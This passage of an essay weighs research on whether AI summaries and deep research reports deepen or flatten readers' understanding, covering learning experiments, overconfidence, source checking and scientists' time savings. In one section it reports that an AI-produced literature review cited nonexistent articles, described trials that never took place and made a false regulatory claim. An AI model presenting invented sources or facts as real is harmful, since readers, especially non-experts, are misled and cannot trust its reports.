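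The second experiment, with 1,979 participants, tested whether Google users had done better because they saw more varied information. Everyone received the same facts, either as a set of linked websites or as a single ChatGPT-style summary, and the summary group still did worse. Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, describes a third experiment that compared Google's standard results with its AI Overview, a machine-written answer above the links. The result was similar.

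Melumad's explanation is that people learn by finding, interpreting and combining sources themselves, and a summary does that work for them. This would apply to research reports too, since a deep research agent offers to combine sources for the reader.

However, the experiments don't show the overconfidence that Messeri and Crockett worry about. The chatbot users reported learning less than the web searchers reported, and they had in fact learned less. That is encouraging, but it only compares the two groups. The participants took no knowledge test, so the chatbot users may still have overestimated their knowledge.

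The chatbot users spent less time learning, so they may have learned as much per minute as the web searchers, or more. Web search looks better for someone with a free afternoon to spend on one topic, but the experiments don't show which is better for someone with ten topics to cover in the same time.

Hedrih adds that participants were paid regardless of the quality of their advice, and that the early experiments had them advise an imaginary friend. Later experiments used topics that mattered to the participants and found the same pattern. Planting vegetables still differs greatly from judging contested research, where people may put in more effort or may find a fluent summary harder to doubt.

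### Confidence against performance

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, measured confidence directly. They had 246 people answer 20 logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test, using ChatGPT at least once per question, and then estimate how many they had got right.

People who took a test with ChatGPT scored about three points more than people who had taken it without AI, and overestimated their scores by about four points, as Renstrom (2026) notes in a column on the study. The three-point gain is less certain because the researchers used a historical comparison group instead of assigning people at random to work with or without ChatGPT, according to PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*. People also overrate themselves without AI, so ChatGPT may not have caused all of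 the overestimation.

A person's score with the tool also differs from her score without it. Suppose someone would get 10 questions right alone, gets 13 right with ChatGPT and believes she got 17. She overestimates her work with the tool by four points. If she takes 17 as a measure of her own ability, she overestimates that by seven, and she'll discover this only when she has to answer without ChatGPT, for example in a meeting.

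Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* used a reasoning test that didn't require participants to read research. It points to a habit of stopping after one prompt, which limits ChatGPT's usefulness more than users realise. That habit would matter for reading as well.

One study of undergraduates comes closer to comparing how learning feels with what people learn. According to *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, which summarises it, students who used ChatGPT reported in a questionnaire that they were more mentally engaged, but they scored lower on a test of multiple-choice and short-answer questions than a control group that studied in the traditional way. Someone who saw only the questionnaire results would have concluded that ChatGPT helped.

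### Do readers open the sources?

If readers regularly opened the cited papers, they would do some of the work that Melumad thinks produces learning, and would catch many misattributed claims. Few studies have directly measured how often readers open them.

Melumad and Yun gave some participants a version of ChatGPT that showed live web links beside its answers. Once people had the summary, they weren't motivated to explore the sources, and their knowledge was still shallower than that of people who had used Google. Readers may therefore not check a report's sources even when it cites them.

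Scientists are presumably more careful. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. The scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more expertise.

That figure doesn't measure how often scientists check sources. Asking for a shorter version counts as following up, but opening three of the cited papers does not. The remaining two-thirds of requests include some whose answers scientists checked elsewhere and others whose answers they accepted without checking.

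Liao and colleagues work for OpenAI, as staff or as a paid contractor, and the scientists they studied had chosen to join a ChatGPT programme. The team also surveyed 251 of the scientists. About 45% said that having to check or correct the model's answers limited its value, according to *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

Readers can also find it hard to check why a tool chose its sources. Dathe and colleagues found that the literature review tools they tested gave little information about this, so a reader could open every source and still not know why it was included.

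### What the tools can do for readers

Many readers, such as officials with no research team, would realistically read nothing if they didn't have an AI summary. None of these experiments included such people, so the results can't show how much a summary adds for them. Even in the invented table, the AI group scored 30 points higher than the people who read nothing.

Summaries can also help people choose what to read. Suppose a researcher has ten hours and each paper takes an hour to read properly. She could choose ten papers by title and find perhaps three of them useful. Or she could spend an hour reading 120 one-sentence summaries, then read the nine most promising papers and find perhaps seven useful. She learns much more the second way, and it hardly matters that the summaries leave out almost everything, because she reads the papers themselves.

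*Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026), a study of people's ordinary web browsing, found signs that using language models is associated with greater individual exploration and a shift in which parts of the web get attention. This is a correlation, and curious people may be quicker to adopt chatbots. Dathe and colleagues also mention an earlier comparison in which tools such as SciSpace substantially cut the time people spent reading papers while still letting them grasp the content quickly.

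The strongest evidence in the tools' favour comes from education. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, a 2026 meta-analysis of randomised trials, pools 12 studies in which 955 students learned with or without language models as personalised learning aids. The students with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher on knowledge tests. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with AI did better than about 70% of the comparison group. *The calculator analogy* reports that four large meta-analyses published in 2025 also found generally positive effects on learning.

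The effects vary widely around the average. The 95% confidence interval for the health students runs from 0.13 to 0.94, so the average effect is probably positive. But the prediction interval, which estimates what a new study might find, runs from −0.81 to 1.88, so the next such aid could help students a great deal or set them back. The reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as very low.

These findings may differ from Melumad and Yun's because the participants were doing different things. Students using a learning aid can get questions, feedback on their mistakes and further explanations, and they usually have an exam to pass. The gardeners could keep prompting ChatGPT, but had little reason to. So the tools may teach better when readers use them to think harder than when they use them to finish sooner. No trial here compares the two uses directly, but this explanation fits both sets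 of results and Aalto's warning about stopping at one prompt.

To think harder about a research paper, a reader might ask a chatbot who the study left out, what result would have disproved its claim, or which earlier study disagrees, then look for the answers in the paper. These questions restore some of the effort that a summary removes, but newcomers often don't know what to ask.

### Seven hours a week

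In surveys, working scientists are enthusiastic about AI, and people often treat that as evidence that it helps scientists understand more. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science*, a September report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Nearly half used AI every day.

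The seven hours is an average among scientists who reported saving time, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). If, hypothetically, a fifth of all the scientists surveyed had saved nothing, the overall average would be 5.6 hours. The team recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, as Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Google also sells one of the tools.

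Among scientists who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saving on checking AI output, but only 46% spent more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes, enough to check 35 claims at three minutes each. That is a little over half of the claims in one report with 60 cited claims, and the same time also has to cover checking code and drafts.

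About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Codreanu and colleagues also report a shift towards safer questions, which is close to what Messeri and Crockett feared. It is hard to tell how much of this AI caused, because the scientists were describing changes in their own work from memory.

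A longer list of hypotheses would not show that scientists understand their field better. It could mean that they have more good ideas, or only that ideas are easier to produce.

### Why time saved doesn't measure understanding

Self-reported time savings do not measure how much a reader learned. A researcher who spends three hours with an AI report, and guesses that reading the papers would have taken ten, will say that she saved seven. She would give the same answer whether she had learned as much as she would have from the papers, half as much or almost nothing. If Melumad is right that the effort of combining sources produces the learning, some of the hours she saved are those in which she would have learned most.

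The scientists in OpenAI's survey estimated that they completed research tasks almost twice as fast with AI, and that coding without it would take nearly three times as long. These estimates may be wrong. 许 reports that Alex Glynn, of the University of Louisville, is sceptical because people judge their own productivity badly and AI enthusiasts judge it even worse. The gain in coding may well be real, since programmers can see whether a program runs, but readers get no such signal when they misunderstand something.

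User preference has a similar weakness. The experts who preferred OpenScholar's answers to human ones were judging how useful the answers looked on a quick reading. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people preferred simple, broad and quantitative explanations, and note that people can feel they understand something when they don't. Readers may therefore prefer a summary that leaves out a study's conditions, because the omission makes it simpler and broader.

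Researchers could test directly whether readers are better informed by asking them to use what they have read, for instance to predict the result of a follow-up study or to identify which of two conflicting trials applies to a particular patient. They would also record how sure readers were of each answer. Such tests are slower and more expensive than surveys, which is probably why surveys are more common.

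### Who gains and who is misled

Prior expertise makes a large difference. In *Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis*, Ong, Merle and colleagues (2025) asked four tools to write a review of oculomics, the study of signs in the eye of diseases elsewhere in the body. The team, eye specialists who know the subject well, chose the best review, which OpenAI's Deep Research produced in February 2025, and had experts and non-experts assess it independently.

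The non-experts struggled to tell the AI-written review from a human-written one. The experts also found it sound on the whole, but they spotted references to articles that don't exist, descriptions of trials that never took place, and a false statement that regulators had approved no AI devices in the field. These factual errors looked harmless to the non-experts. Later sections of the longer reviews also had fewer citations, so a reader who checked only the opening pages would have got too favourable an impression.

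The experiment covers one subject and an old version of the tool, and newer ones probably make fewer such errors. It still illustrates how people trust AI more outside their own field, where they are least able to catch its mistakes. But newcomers also have the most to learn from a decent overview. Experts risk less, and Messeri and Crockett accept that the risk may be low when people use AI for tasks they could do themselves.

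A newcomer could ask a colleague in the field for a list of the most relevant papers and include it in the prompt. When Ong's team included such a list, the tool invented fewer references and relied somewhat less on mainstream ideas. The colleague could supply the list in a few minutes, and might mention a dispute that appears in no summary.

It matters whether readers use a tool to find papers or use it instead of reading them. Ten fluent pages may make readers feel they understand a field, while a list of titles is unlikely to. Melumad recommends chatbots for quick factual answers but not as the only way to develop deep knowledge. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, a 2026 study that tracked students' eye movements, describes a middle course in which people use AI to clarify a problem and suggest keywords, then use a search engine to confirm facts and check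 sources. Dathe and colleagues found the tools most useful early in a project, for overviews and exploration, and less dependable when a researcher needed an exact figure.

Whether a claim is worth checking also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a check takes three minutes and catches any error, and 10% of the tool's claims are wrong. Checking is then worthwhile if acting on a false claim would be worse than losing 30 minutes (3 / 0.1). If only 2% are wrong, the threshold rises to two and a half hours. So readers can usually skip the check when choosing what to read next, but not when setting a drug dose.

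Overconfidence is harmful because it raises that threshold. An official who thinks 1% of the claims are wrong, when 10% are, will check only those that would waste more than five hours of her time if they were false. She'll accept without checking every claim that could waste between half an hour and five hours, and about one in ten of those will be false.
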